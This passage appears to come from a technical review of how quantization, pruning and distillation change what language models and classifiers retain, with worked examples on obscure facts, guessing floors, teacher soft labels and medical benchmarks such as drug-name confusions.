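All these tests used a technique called rotation, which spreads out outliers before rounding. The computer multiplies a group of activations by a matrix that mixes every value with every other, rounds the mixture and then reverses the mixing. For four values, the matrix can be

$$H = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

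Rounding the values 7.0, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.2 directly to 4 bits gives a step of 1, and the three small values become zero. Multiplying by *H* first gives 3.6, 3.0, 3.8 and 3.6, with a step of 0.54. After rounding these and multiplying by *H* again, the values are 7.33, 0.27, −0.27 and 0.27. The large value is less accurate than with direct rounding, but the small ones keep their signs and approximate sizes.

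One type of signal in Qwen3-4B has 9,728 values, and QuaRot, a standard rotation method, has no matrix of that width. Sathyanarayanan and Xu first rotated the signal in 19 separate blocks of 512. Each outlier stayed within its own block, and 49 per cent of the values still rounded to zero, compared with about 20 per cent for fully rotated signals. They then combined two smaller matrices into one that covers the full width, which reduced the loss on TriviaQA from 11.2 to 6.0 points and on NQ-Open from 7.2 to 5.6. For inputs of 256 tokens or more, the full-width rotation took about as long as rotating in blocks.

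Other models gain less from this repair. On Qwen2.5-7B, the loss on TriviaQA fell from 3.8 to 1.8 points and the loss on NQ-Open hardly changed. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, where blocks already spread the outliers well, the repair had no measurable benefit. Ten of 42 popular models have at least one width that QuaRot can't rotate in one piece. In some of them, part of the loss that seems unavoidable at 4 bits may come from a poor choice of rotation.

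### Famous and obscure subjects

Wu and colleagues measured obscurity differently. Their main test was PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions covering 16 types of fact, such as a film's director or the country a place is in. They sorted the questions by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page, which indicates how well known the subject is, and divided them into three equal groups, from the most viewed (the head) through the middle to the least viewed (the tail). They also used Head-to-Tail, which has 18,171 questions about films, books, research and general knowledge, and ranks subjects by signals such as page traffic or number of ratings.

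They compressed Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B with 11 methods, including four kinds of weight quantization, and did not retrain the pruned models. For each group *g* they computed how far its retention departed from the model's overall retention, in percentage points:

$$RS_g = 100 \times \left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{c,g}}{\text{Acc}_{0,g}} - \frac{\text{Acc}_c}{\text{Acc}_0}\right)$$

Acc is accuracy, with *c* for the compressed model and 0 for the full-precision one. A positive number means the group kept more of its accuracy than the model did overall. The table gives the range across the three models on PopQA.

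| Compression | Tail | Head |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit GPTQ, AWQ and OmniQuant | within 5.3 of zero | within 5.3 of zero |
| Half of the individual weights removed | +16.5 to +28.4 | −1.3 to −13.8 |
| Two of every four or four of every eight weights removed | +22.7 to +39.5 | −3.6 to −14.4 |

The three common weight-rounding methods in the first row barely changed the balance between famous and obscure subjects. AQLM, which was designed for very low precision, did change it, with a tail shift of +22.0 even in its 4-bit version of Llama. Removing whole layers produced the largest differences. With one such method, ShortGPT, the tail kept up to 52.7 points more of its accuracy than the head.

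On PopQA, the tail shift exceeded the head shift in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting. On Head-to-Tail, it did so in 82 of 105, and the differences were generally smaller. Compressed models still answered more questions about famous subjects than about obscure ones in nearly all cases. Obscure facts did better only when measured as a share of what the model could answer before compression.

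### Lost answers, new answers and confidence

Wu and colleagues also counted individual losses, meaning questions that the full-precision model answered correctly and the compressed one did not. The loss rates they report must be shares of the answers that were right before compression, as the paper's text describes them. The paper's formula instead divides by all the questions in the group, which can't produce the reported rates. Full-precision Llama answered 26 per cent of PopQA correctly, so it could lose at most 26 per cent of all questions, but the reported loss after removing the smallest 70 per cent of weights is 99.4 per cent. Sathyanarayanan and Xu also divide by the number of answers that were right before compression.

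With that denominator, even mild compression replaces many answers. Llama lost 22.3 per cent of its correct PopQA answers with 4-bit GPTQ and 35.0 per cent when ShortGPT removed 5 per cent of its layers. Accuracy can stay much steadier than this because retention also includes new correct answers:

$$\text{retention} = 1 - \text{loss rate} + \frac{\text{new correct answers}}{\text{old correct answers}}$$

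A model that loses 22 of 100 correct answers and gains 15 others has a retention of 93 per cent.

This matters most on Head-to-Tail. The tail kept a larger share of its accuracy than the head in 82 combinations, but the head lost a larger share of its correct answers in only 48. So in at least 34 combinations, about a third of the total, the tail came out ahead only because it gained relatively more new correct answers. Rounding or pruning gives a model no new source of facts, so some of these gains may be facts it already stored but failed to produce, and others are probably lucky guesses. On PopQA, the head lost a larger share of its correct answers in 93 of 105 combinations, so new correct answers can't be the whole explanation there.

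A user can't rely on low confidence to identify the lost facts. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that the compressed model gave to its own answer, calibrated on a fifth of the questions so that about half of the answers with a confidence of 0.5 are correct. With 4-bit GPTQ, Llama's median confidence in its new wrong answers was 0.50 for the tail, 0.56 for the middle and 0.60 for the head. These are roughly twice its average confidence, since it could answer only about a quarter of all PopQA questions. Confidence was higher for the head than for the tail in only 55 of the 105 combinations on PopQA, so this order is not general. With 2-bit GPTQ, confidence fell close to zero, but Llama could answer only about 1 per cent of the questions.

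### How a guessing floor reverses the order

Suppose compression lowers accuracy on famous subjects from 50 to 40 per cent and on obscure ones from 15 to 13.5 per cent. The tail then appears to survive better, with a retention of 90 per cent against 80 for the head. But suppose also that the guessing floor is 10 per cent in both groups. Only accuracy above it reflects stored facts, so the fair measure, with *g* as the floor, is

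$$\text{corrected retention} = \frac{\text{Acc}_c - g}{\text{Acc}_0 - g}$$

| Group | Full precision | Compressed | Retention | Retention above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 50% | 40% | 80% | 75% |
| Tail | 15% | 13.5% | 90% | 70% |

The head now survives compression better, and with these invented scores any floor above about 8.8 per cent reverses the order. The starting scores are close to the real ones. Llama's overall accuracy was 26 per cent, and it scored about 30 points higher on the head than on the other two groups, which implies roughly 46 per cent on the head and 16 per cent on each of the others.

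A theory of how models recall facts also suggests that the tail should do worse. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on topics ranging from very broad to very narrow and scored how accurate the references were. For 16 conventional models, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

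The number of weights in the model (*P*) and the number of publications on the topic (*S*) together explained 60 per cent of the variation in quality. According to Smith and colleagues, a fact that appears often in training leaves a stronger signal, and a larger model has less interference between facts.

They tested no compressed models, but their curve can serve as a benchmark. If compression lowers the sum inside the brackets by the same amount for every fact, then a drop in head accuracy from 50 to 40 per cent implies a drop in tail accuracy from 15 to 10.5 per cent. The tail would then keep 70 per cent of its accuracy, so a tail that keeps 90 per cent would need another explanation, such as guessing.

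### How guessable the tail of PopQA is

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which introduced PopQA, gives evidence that models guess some answers but doesn't estimate how accurate guessing alone would be on obscure facts. It notes that models can infer some answers from the subject's name, such as a person's nationality, and that they often give the most common answer when few are possible, such as "red" for a colour. Accuracy on the country questions was high and did not depend on how well known the place was. For directors, accuracy rose clearly with popularity, as expected if the model must have learned the answer.

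Scores on the 4,000 least popular questions also hardly depended on model size. Two models with 6 and 20 billion weights scored 15 and 16 per cent, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19. Over the whole dataset, GPT-3 scored 35 per cent and the model with 20 billion weights scored 25. If most of the correct answers to the least popular questions came from stored facts, one would expect GPT-3 to have a clearer advantage on them too. Guessing would produce similar scores across model sizes, but so would a set of facts that are easy for every model.

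When ShortGPT removed 5 per cent of Llama's layers, the model lost 38 to 40 per cent of its correct answers in Wu and colleagues' middle and head groups, but only 19 per cent in the tail. The middle group's accuracy before compression was also far below the head's, so if a low starting score alone explained the tail's advantage, the middle group should have shared it. The tail's correct answers were evidently more likely to survive compression. They may include more answers that follow from the type of question or the subject's name.

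Question types with guessable answers are common in datasets like this. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) uses a classification of the 24 question types in EntityQuestions, a collection similar to PopQA. A type is hard to guess if it has many possible answers, as with people's names, and easy if a model can fall back on common answers, as with professions. Only four of the 24 types were both hard to guess and clear about what counts as an answer: a product's manufacturer, a musician's label, a book's author and a person's spouse.

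*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) offers a way to identify individual guesses. It asks the same question about subjects with low popularity in several wordings, and counts an answer as guesswork if it is among the model's top three for only one wording. Running this test on PopQA's tail before and after compression would show how many of the surviving answers are guesses of this kind. The test would miss consistent guesses, though, such as always naming the same country.

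Guesses may also survive compression. *DB-LLM* (2024) reports that models with extremely low-bit weights are about 1.6 times as likely to predict common tokens as rare ones. A model that falls back on common words will still get many country and colour questions right. But Wu and colleagues' most heavily compressed models scored close to zero in every group, so the correction for guessing applies only while the model can still give sensible answers.

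### Why both results can hold

The two measures of obscurity classify guessable questions differently. For example, a question might be about which country a little-known village with a recognisably Polish name is in. All four of Sathyanarayanan and Xu's models would probably answer "Poland", so their method would count this as a widely known fact. Few people look up the village, so Wu and colleagues' method would put the same fact in the tail. If the compressed model still answers correctly, that raises the score of the well-known group in one study and of the obscure group in the other, so the same model could produce both results.

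The studies also used different kinds of compression, as Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded activations, while Wu and colleagues rounded or pruned weights. Three of Wu and colleagues' four methods for 4-bit weights produced small differences between popularity groups, so most of the disagreement comes from AQLM, lower precision and pruning. The models also differed in size, with 2 to 4 billion weights in one study and 8 to 9 billion in the other.

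A third test used ordinary quantized files, and its results agree with Sathyanarayanan and Xu. In *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, Migdał ran 55 compressed versions of Qwen3.6 27B on 1,400 trivia questions in seven tiers of obscurity. An easy question was which strait separates Sicily from mainland Italy, and one of the hardest was the year a particular bridge opened in a small Spanish town. Versions with 5 or more bits per weight did as well as the original, and 2-bit versions did worst. Migdał reports that the models lost the most obscure facts first. But the original model scored 99.5 per cent on the easiest tier, 38 per cent on the fourth and only 3 to 4 per cent on the last two. Scores on the last two tiers could therefore hardly fall, so the pattern must come mainly from the tiers in between.

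On balance, the evidence suggests that quantization removes obscure facts first when the answer can't be guessed. The question is more open for pruning, because Wu and colleagues found a large and regular advantage for PopQA's tail, and no study has yet measured how much of it comes from guessing.

### Larger models and earlier tests

In *Through a Compressed Lens*, larger models lose less when compressed, and the figures show by how much. They cover four sizes of Qwen2.5 and 9,696 factual queries from the LRE dataset. The 4-bit column in the table gives the range over three compression methods.

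| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3% | 63.0–63.2% | 60.1–60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.1% | 73.0–73.1% | 25.2–70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.5% | 72.4% | 70.5–71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.3% | 78.2–78.3% | 76.7–76.8% |

At 8 bits, the models lost at most a quarter of a point. At 4 bits, the smallest model kept about 95 to 96 per cent of its score and the largest kept 98. The 14-billion-parameter model kept 96 to 97 per cent with two of the 4-bit methods but fell to 25.2 with GPTQ. The GPTQ version still correctly classified how two sentences relate in 78.5 per cent of cases, compared with 69.5 for the full-precision model, so it was not broken in general. Either it lost most of its facts but could still do this three-way classification, or something went wrong in the recall test.

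An early study, *The Cost of Compression* by Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues (2023), had BERT and similar models fill in a missing word in factual sentences. Removing up to 30 per cent of the weights did little harm, but factual knowledge declined rapidly when more than 50 per cent were removed. Simple 8-bit quantization of weights and activations did about as much harm as removing 30 to 50 per cent of the weights, and far more than quantizing weights to 8 bits did in Qwen2.5. The study averaged over all the facts in each test, so its results don't show whether the models lost well-known or obscure facts first.

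### Obscure subjects with coarse answers

How obscure a subject is and how fine a distinction a question requires are separate things. A question about an obscure subject can be coarse, such as which country a little-known village is in, and a question about a well-known subject can be fine, such as who directed a famous film. All these tests marked answers only as right or wrong, so we can't tell from them whether a wrong answer to the film question was a sibling error, such as another director of the same kind of film, or an unrelated person.

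PopQA's question types differ roughly in how fine a distinction they require. Questions about country or colour are easy to guess because they have few possible answers, each shared by many subjects, while questions about directors or authors require one name out of thousands. If most of the correct answers about obscure subjects that survive compression are to the easily guessed questions, Wu and colleagues' result would fit the hypothesis, because the model would have kept coarse facts, such as roughly where a village is, and lost finer ones, such as who directed a film. Their published scores combine all 16 question types, so the scores can't confirm this.

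## Students trained to imitate a larger model

Distillation could protect fine distinctions, because the teacher's probabilities show the student which classes resemble each other, which an ordinary label does not. It could also weaken them, because the student has fewer weights to store them in, and developers who keep only the teacher's top few outputs discard the rare outputs. Jarvis and colleagues' simulation also suggests that drift should be clearest in small networks that keep training, as students do.

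### What the teacher's probabilities add

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its usual form. A network assigns each class a raw score *z* and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly, so that small values carry more weight. The teacher's probabilities are soft labels, and the student learns from them and from the correct label *y* together:

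$$L = (1-\alpha)\,(-\ln q_y) + \alpha\, T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \ln\frac{p_i^{(T)}}{q_i^{(T)}}$$

Here *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* the student's. The first term uses only the correct label. The second measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at temperature *T*, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The factor *T*² keeps the second term's influence roughly constant when the temperature changes.

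Suppose the picture shows a robin and the temperature is 1. The table compares two invented students with their teacher.

| Network | Robin | Canary | Lorry | Loss from the label | Distance from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | – | 0 |
| Student A | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Student B | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Both students give "robin" a probability of 0.60, so the ordinary label penalises them equally. The soft label penalises student B more, because B confuses the robin with a lorry. Matryoshka training would have penalised both equally, since its loss depended only on the probability of the exact class.

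Kim (2025), in *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher*, splits the distance from the teacher into two parts:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \text{KL}(p_G\,\|\,q_G) + \sum_G p_G\, \text{KL}(\tilde p_G\,\|\,\tilde q_G)$$

The first part compares the total probability of each group of classes, and the second compares how the probability is divided within each group. Kim groups classes by how common they are, but the equation holds for any grouping. If the groups are birds and vehicles, student A's distance of 0.23 comes entirely from the second, fine part, and student B's distance of 0.37 comes entirely from the first, coarse part. In this example, a student too small to match the teacher on both parts would lower its loss more by getting the category right. Distillation may therefore favour coarse categories because of its objective as well as the student's size.

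Soft labels can also carry a lot of fine information. Hinton and colleagues trained a teacher that made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits. A smaller student network made 146 errors when trained alone and 74 when it also learned from the teacher. They then removed every 3 from the student's training pictures. The student still recognised 87 per cent of the 3s in the test. This rose to 98.6 per cent after the researchers adjusted how readily it answered "3", but they chose the adjustment using the test pictures, so the higher figure is somewhat inflated. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for pictures of other digits.

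Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation*, found a similar benefit for two sibling classes, cats and dogs. On CIFAR-10, a student trained without a teacher disagreed with the larger network mostly about these two classes, and distillation reduced the disagreements. On ImageNet, they counted the classes on which two networks differed significantly, much as Hooker and colleagues did for pruned classifiers. Raising the distillation temperature from 2 to 10 reduced this count for student and teacher from 314 to 86. The student's strengths and weaknesses across classes became more like the teacher's.

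### Gains on average, losses on the hardest classes

Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) had already asked in *Teacher's pet* whether distillation helps every class. They compared students trained with and without distillation on ordinary datasets and on long-tailed versions, in which some classes have far fewer training images than others. The teacher and student had the same architecture. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

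| Dataset | Average | Hardest class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.55 | +0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.93 | +3.33 |
| ImageNet | −0.03 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed | +1.92 | +4.40 |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | +2.17 | −1.46 |
| ImageNet, long-tailed | +0.21 | 0.00 |

Accuracy on the hardest class rose on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and fell on ordinary ImageNet, so class rarity alone does not predict harm. The zero in the last row is uninformative because both students got every picture in their hardest class wrong. The loss on long-tailed CIFAR-100 is also weak evidence, because the dataset has only 100 test pictures per class, so 1.46 points is one or two pictures, and the hardest class may differ between the two students.

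A second ImageNet test is more convincing because it averages over the ten hardest classes and covers six pairings of teacher and student. Accuracy on those classes fell in all six. When an 18-layer student was trained to imitate a 34-layer teacher, average accuracy rose by 0.15 points, but accuracy on the ten hardest classes fell by 3.60. It still fell by 2.60 points when the student also had 34 layers, so a lack of capacity can't be the whole cause.

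Lukasik and colleagues attribute the harm to the teacher's confident mistakes. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, they sorted the classes into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five of the groups, the teacher on average gave some wrong class more probability than the right one, and the student generally did even worse. They did not check whether the wrong class was a sibling of the right one, so the results don't show whether the errors passed to the student were fine, such as confusing two kinds of bird, or coarse.

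### Frequent and rare species

In *SiNGER*, Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) distilled a vision transformer with 304 million weights into one with 5.7 million. They tested the networks on iNaturalist 2019, a collection of wildlife photographs, and reported separate scores for frequent and rare species. Species are fine distinctions by definition. FitNet is an older distillation method. SiNGER, the paper's own method, first reduces extreme values in the teacher's internal signals.

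| Network | Frequent species | Rare species |
|---|---|---|
| Large teacher | 74.21% | 61.24% |
| Small network, no distillation | 48.10% | 32.22% |
| Small student, FitNet | 44.69% | 26.50% |
| Small student, SiNGER | 48.37% | 24.96% |

At first sight, distillation with SiNGER does not reduce accuracy on frequent species but reduces it by more than seven points on rare ones. The SiNGER student keeps 65 per cent of the teacher's accuracy on frequent species and 41 per cent on rare ones, compared with 65 and 53 per cent for the small network without distillation.

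However, the rows differ in more than distillation. The two students learned only to reproduce the teacher's internal signals for ImageNet pictures, without class labels. Yu and colleagues do not state which pictures the undistilled networks were trained on. Developers often train such networks on a much larger collection that includes many more plants and animals, and the other scores fit that explanation. The undistilled small network is about 3 points better than the SiNGER student on iNaturalist as a whole but 12.6 points worse on ImageNet. A different large network, DeiT-III-L, scores 4.5 points above the teacher on ImageNet but 13.8 below it on iNaturalist. If the undistilled small network was trained on more wildlife pictures, the table is weak evidence of how distillation affects rare species.

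Yu and colleagues offer another explanation, that the students inherited the teacher's uncertainty about rare species, but it is not convincing. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when a network spreads its probability more evenly, and the teacher's entropy was only 0.4 per cent higher for rare species than for frequent ones. The students also never learned from the teacher's class probabilities.

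The same students did not lose fine distinctions on every dataset. Across four datasets of aircraft, pets, dishes and flowers, the small network averaged 62.0 per cent without distillation and 64.6 with SiNGER. These comparisons have the same problem with training data, and none measures accuracy on broad categories. Grading the iNaturalist answers by genus or family as well as by species would show whether the students' extra mistakes on rare species were confusions between related species.

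### Correcting a biased teacher

Kim's equation also weights each group's fine part by the probability the teacher gives the group, so a teacher can give a student weak training on rare classes without making any single large mistake. On the balanced version of CIFAR-100, Kim's teacher divided its probability almost equally among three groups of classes. On the long-tailed version, in one batch of pictures, it gave 44 per cent to the frequent classes, 30 per cent to the middle group and 26 per cent to the rare ones. The student therefore received the weakest training signal for telling the rare classes apart.

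Kim's method rescales the teacher's probabilities so that the three groups receive equal totals over a batch, and gives the three fine parts equal weight. On long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, it outperformed existing distillation methods overall and on rare classes, and the student outperformed its teacher in nearly all cases. Some of the drop in performance on rare classes under standard distillation therefore comes from the objective, and developers can avoid it without using a larger student.

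### Keeping only some of the teacher's outputs

A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, at every position in a text. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) reports that storing all of Llama 3's probabilities for a trillion tokens of training text would take 128 petabytes. Developers who want to run the teacher only once therefore often save only the probabilities of its most likely tokens.

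Keeping only the teacher's most probable tokens sets the target for every other token to zero, so training pushes the student away from rare words even where they are correct. It also makes the student overconfident about the tokens that remain. Anshumann and colleagues suggest drawing tokens at random, each with the probability the teacher gives it. If the teacher gives "dunnock" a probability of one in a thousand, a list of the top 12 will probably omit it every time. Random sampling picks it about once in a thousand draws, so its average target matches the teacher's probability.

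They tested both methods on students with 300 million weights and a teacher with 3 billion. The table converts their results to perplexity.

| Teacher tokens kept at each position | Most probable | Randomly sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.3 | 15.6 |
| 12 | 17.6 | 15.6 |
| 25 | 16.8 | 15.6 |

The student's perplexity was 16.6 without distillation and 15.6 when it was trained on all of the teacher's probabilities. Keeping only the teacher's top 25 tokens or fewer was worse than having no teacher, but keeping five random tokens worked as well as the full set. The methods ranked in the same order when the teacher had 8 billion weights and the student had 3 billion.

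The result shows that the less probable outputs contain information the student needs, but not that this information is mostly about fine distinctions. The unlikely tokens at a given position include other words from the same category as the right one, other ways of continuing the sentence, and noise, and perplexity averages over all of them.

A student may produce a narrower range of outputs even when it is trained on complete soft labels. In *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, Cha and Cho (2025) found that distillation improves the quality of samples but reduces how much of the range of possible outputs they cover, both in a simulation and in small language models. Such a student might write fluently about birds but name fewer species, although the study did not measure species or any other categories.

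### High scores on multiple-choice tests

A comparison of compression methods by von Rad and colleagues seems to show that students keep most of their teachers' knowledge. One student, Minitron-Depth, was made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and then applying distillation. It kept 92.25 per cent of the original's score on knowledge tests but only 46.96 per cent on reasoning tests. Quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B kept more than 97 per cent on knowledge tests.

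The knowledge score averages several multiple-choice tests, three of which appear below. MMLU covers school and professional subjects, ARC-Challenge contains difficult science questions, and HellaSwag requires choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text. The last column subtracts the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Minitron-Depth | Retention | Retention above guessing |
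|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.4% | 60.9% | 99% | 99% |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.5% | 45.7% | 85% | 72% |
| HellaSwag | 79.1% | 69.5% | 88% | 82% |

Guessing hides part of the loss on two of the tests but none on MMLU. Even so, a high MMLU score doesn't show that the student could produce the same answers without seeing the options. As in the ibuprofen example, the wrong options may be too different from the right one to test a fine distinction. A student that gives Elgar a higher probability than Holst as the composer of *The Planets* would answer an open-ended question with Elgar, but could still choose correctly if the options were Holst, Mozart, Verdi and Chopin.

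Von Rad and colleagues add that developers usually validate compression methods on this kind of knowledge test, so the methods may have come to favour what those tests measure. Wang (2026) argues more generally, in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, that a student that matches its teacher's headline score has not necessarily kept the teacher's other abilities. The paper lists rare cases among the losses that such scores miss.

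He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, give direct evidence that the two formats can diverge. They took a model with 1 billion weights, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 60 billion more, either in the ordinary way or with a teacher of 7 billion weights. They used the same starting model and text in both cases.

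| Test | Format | Ordinary training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 43.6% | 49.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple choice | 51.1% | 61.9% |
| TriviaQA | Open answer | 56.7% | 53.9% |
| Natural Questions | Open answer | 25.5% | 24.7% |
| SimpleQA | Open answer | 8.7% | 8.4% |

The distilled model did slightly worse on the open questions, which mostly ask for a specific name, date or place, although the first two rows alone would suggest that distillation had added knowledge. These results don't compare coarse and fine versions of the same fact, because the tests use different questions and scores on MMLU and ARC also depend on reasoning.

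He and colleagues explain the result by looking at which facts the student still had to learn. They sorted the questions into fifths by how widely the teacher spread its probability over possible answers. Before the extra training, the student knew 67 per cent of the facts in the fifth where the teacher was most certain and 5 per cent in the fifth where it was least certain. Most of the facts left to learn were therefore ones for which the teacher's predictions were least helpful. In the least certain fifth, distillation reinforced the correct answer about half as strongly as ordinary training did.

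The size and direction of the effect depend on the stage of training. When students started from random weights, a moderate amount of distillation improved both reasoning and open recall. After the final stages that turn a model into an assistant, the gap on TriviaQA halved to 1.4 points, and the distilled model was slightly ahead on the other two open tests. Scores rose to 54.9 per cent on TriviaQA and 51.6 on MMLU when distillation was used only for the fifth of tokens where the teacher's predictions were most certain, and ordinary training for the rest.

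### Separating the causes

A student can differ from its teacher in size, architecture, training data and objective, so a gap between their scores could come from one or more of these. With a quantized model, differences from the original come from rounding, because the two have the same layers and training history.

The Minitron models differ from the original Llama in all four ways. Their developers first trained the teacher further on about 100 billion tokens, then distilled the students on another 94 billion. Architecture alone made a large difference between two students that were about the same size and were distilled the same way. Minitron-Width, which is narrower than the original, kept 61 per cent of the reasoning score, while Minitron-Depth, which is shallower, kept 47 per cent.

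Whether distillation helps or hurts can depend on the training data. *Different Corpora, Different Skills* (2026) compares small models trained on text from Britannica with others trained on BabyLM, a collection made for research on small models. In one test, a model must keep track of the state of objects in a story. When the models were trained on the smaller of two amounts of text, distillation raised the score from 26.1 to 37.1 per cent for Britannica and lowered it from 23.1 to 14.8 per cent for BabyLM. With the larger amount, it changed both scores by less than half a point.

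Lukasik et al. and He et al. trained the same student with and without a teacher. This isolates the effect of the training objective and shows what the teacher adds, but a student that gains from distillation may still be much less accurate than its teacher. To measure what is lost by using a smaller network, researchers would have to train networks of several sizes on the same data with the same objective and grade each answer for both the exact class and the broad category, which none of these distillation studies did.

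## Drug names and doses

Two drugs from the same class, or two doses of the same drug, can differ tenfold in effect, so knowing the class is not enough to use a drug safely. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit that collects reports of medication errors, lists hydromorphone and morphine as drug names that people confuse. Both are opioid painkillers, but injected hydromorphone is roughly five to seven times as strong. The institute also warns against writing a dose as "1.0 mg", because someone who misses the decimal point will read 10 mg.

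Confusing these two drugs is a sibling error. If compression makes such errors more common, a medical model could become more dangerous while its answers still look plausible. A test that gives credit for naming the right drug class would not detect the change.

Drug names also indicate the drug's class. *Ampicillin*, for example, ends in "-cillin", like other penicillins. A compressed model could use that ending to identify ampicillin as a penicillin even if it retained nothing else about the drug, so it may score well on questions about drug classes by guessing from names. *What's in a Name?* (2026) tests whether such endings mislead language models, using real drugs, invented ones such as "dimicillin", and made-up words with no drug-like ending.

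### Eight biomedical datasets

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Large Language Models in Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, tested 12 models, many of them with about 70 billion weights. They found "negligible performance degradation" at 8 and 4 bits. The table averages their scores for four general-purpose models, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two rows give accuracy, and the others give F1, which combines the share of correct items the model found with the share of its answers that were correct.

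| Dataset | Task | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoC | Label cancer research abstracts by topic | 46.9 | 44.7 | 46.4 |
| LitCovid | Label COVID-19 papers by topic | 48.3 | 46.8 | 48.2 |
| BC5CDR-chemical | Find the chemical names in a text | 69.5 | 67.7 | 68.5 |
| NCBI Disease | Find the disease names in a text | 37.3 | 37.5 | 37.4 |
| ChemProt | Say how a chemical and a protein in a text are related | 33.6 | 32.0 | 32.2 |
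| DDI2013 | Say how two drugs in a text interact | 52.5 | 50.4 | 51.3 |
| MedQA | Answer multiple-choice medical exam questions | 63.3 | 58.7 | 61.3 |
| PubMedQA | Answer research questions | 52.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 |

None of these tasks has a score for doses, and none requires the model to produce a drug's name from memory. In BC5CDR-chemical, the model can copy the names from the text, as in Singh and colleagues' sentence probe, so a good score doesn't show that the compressed model retains information about what the chemicals do. Some MedQA questions ask for a drug, but the model chooses from a list, and the study has no separate score for those questions.

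Llama-3.3-70B lost much more than the average, falling from 73.2 to 55.5 on MedQA at 8 bits, although its 4-bit version scored 70.5. The other three models hardly changed at 8 bits. In the version published in November 2026, the researchers no longer call the losses negligible, and they conclude that the losses depend on the task and the model. Two medical models also did much worse at 8 bits in some tests. The researchers link this to repetitive or badly formed answers, not simply to lost medical knowledge. A model can therefore fail a medical test at low precision for reasons unrelated to how fine a distinction the test requires.

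### Smaller medical models

Clinics that can't send patient data to a cloud service often need models with far fewer than 70 billion weights. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) tested five models with 7 to 8 billion weights. At 8 bits, none lost more than 1.9 per cent of its score on three tests with fixed answer options. At 4 bits, BioMistral-7B, a model trained on medical text, lost 19.7 per cent of its score on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The researchers conclude that 4-bit quantization damages broad knowledge more than focused reasoning.

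The scores give little support for that conclusion. BioMistral-7B fell from 21.3 to 17.1 per cent, but MedMCQA has four options per question, so random guessing would average 25. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 17.8 per cent even at full precision. Scores this far below chance suggest a problem with the answer format or with how the scoring program read the answers. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured 37.8 per cent on MedMCQA for the closely related Llama-3-8B in *CMedBench*.

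Gao and colleagues compared several compression methods without retraining. The table gives their MedMCQA results for Llama-3-8B, with retention before and after correcting for guessing.

| Compression | Accuracy | Retention | Retention above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | – | – |
| 4-bit weights, AWQ | 37.2% | 98% | 95% |
| 4-bit weights, GPTQ | 35.6% | 94% | 83% |
| 4-bit weights and activations, SmoothQuant | 29.1% | 77% | 32% |
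| Half the weights removed, Wanda | 32.0% | 85% | 54% |
| About a quarter of the layers removed, ShortGPT | 27.4% | 72% | 18% |

Two of the methods keep less than a third of the model's above-chance accuracy, although their plain retention, the share of the original accuracy that remains, is above 70 per cent. The paper's summary score makes the losses look even smaller because it is the base-2 logarithm of one plus the retention, which turns ShortGPT's 72 per cent into 0.78. Even the figures corrected for guessing are weak evidence about individual drugs, because the paper doesn't report results for drug questions separately from those for anatomy or diagnosis.

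Tests of models made for phones have a similar gap. *MedPsy* (2026) presents medical models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. In the common 4-bit format Q4_K_M, both models' average scores on a set of medical tests stayed within one point of their 16-bit averages. A 3-bit version of the larger model did better than an 8-bit version of the smaller one, at about the same file size. An average like this could hide the loss of many doses.

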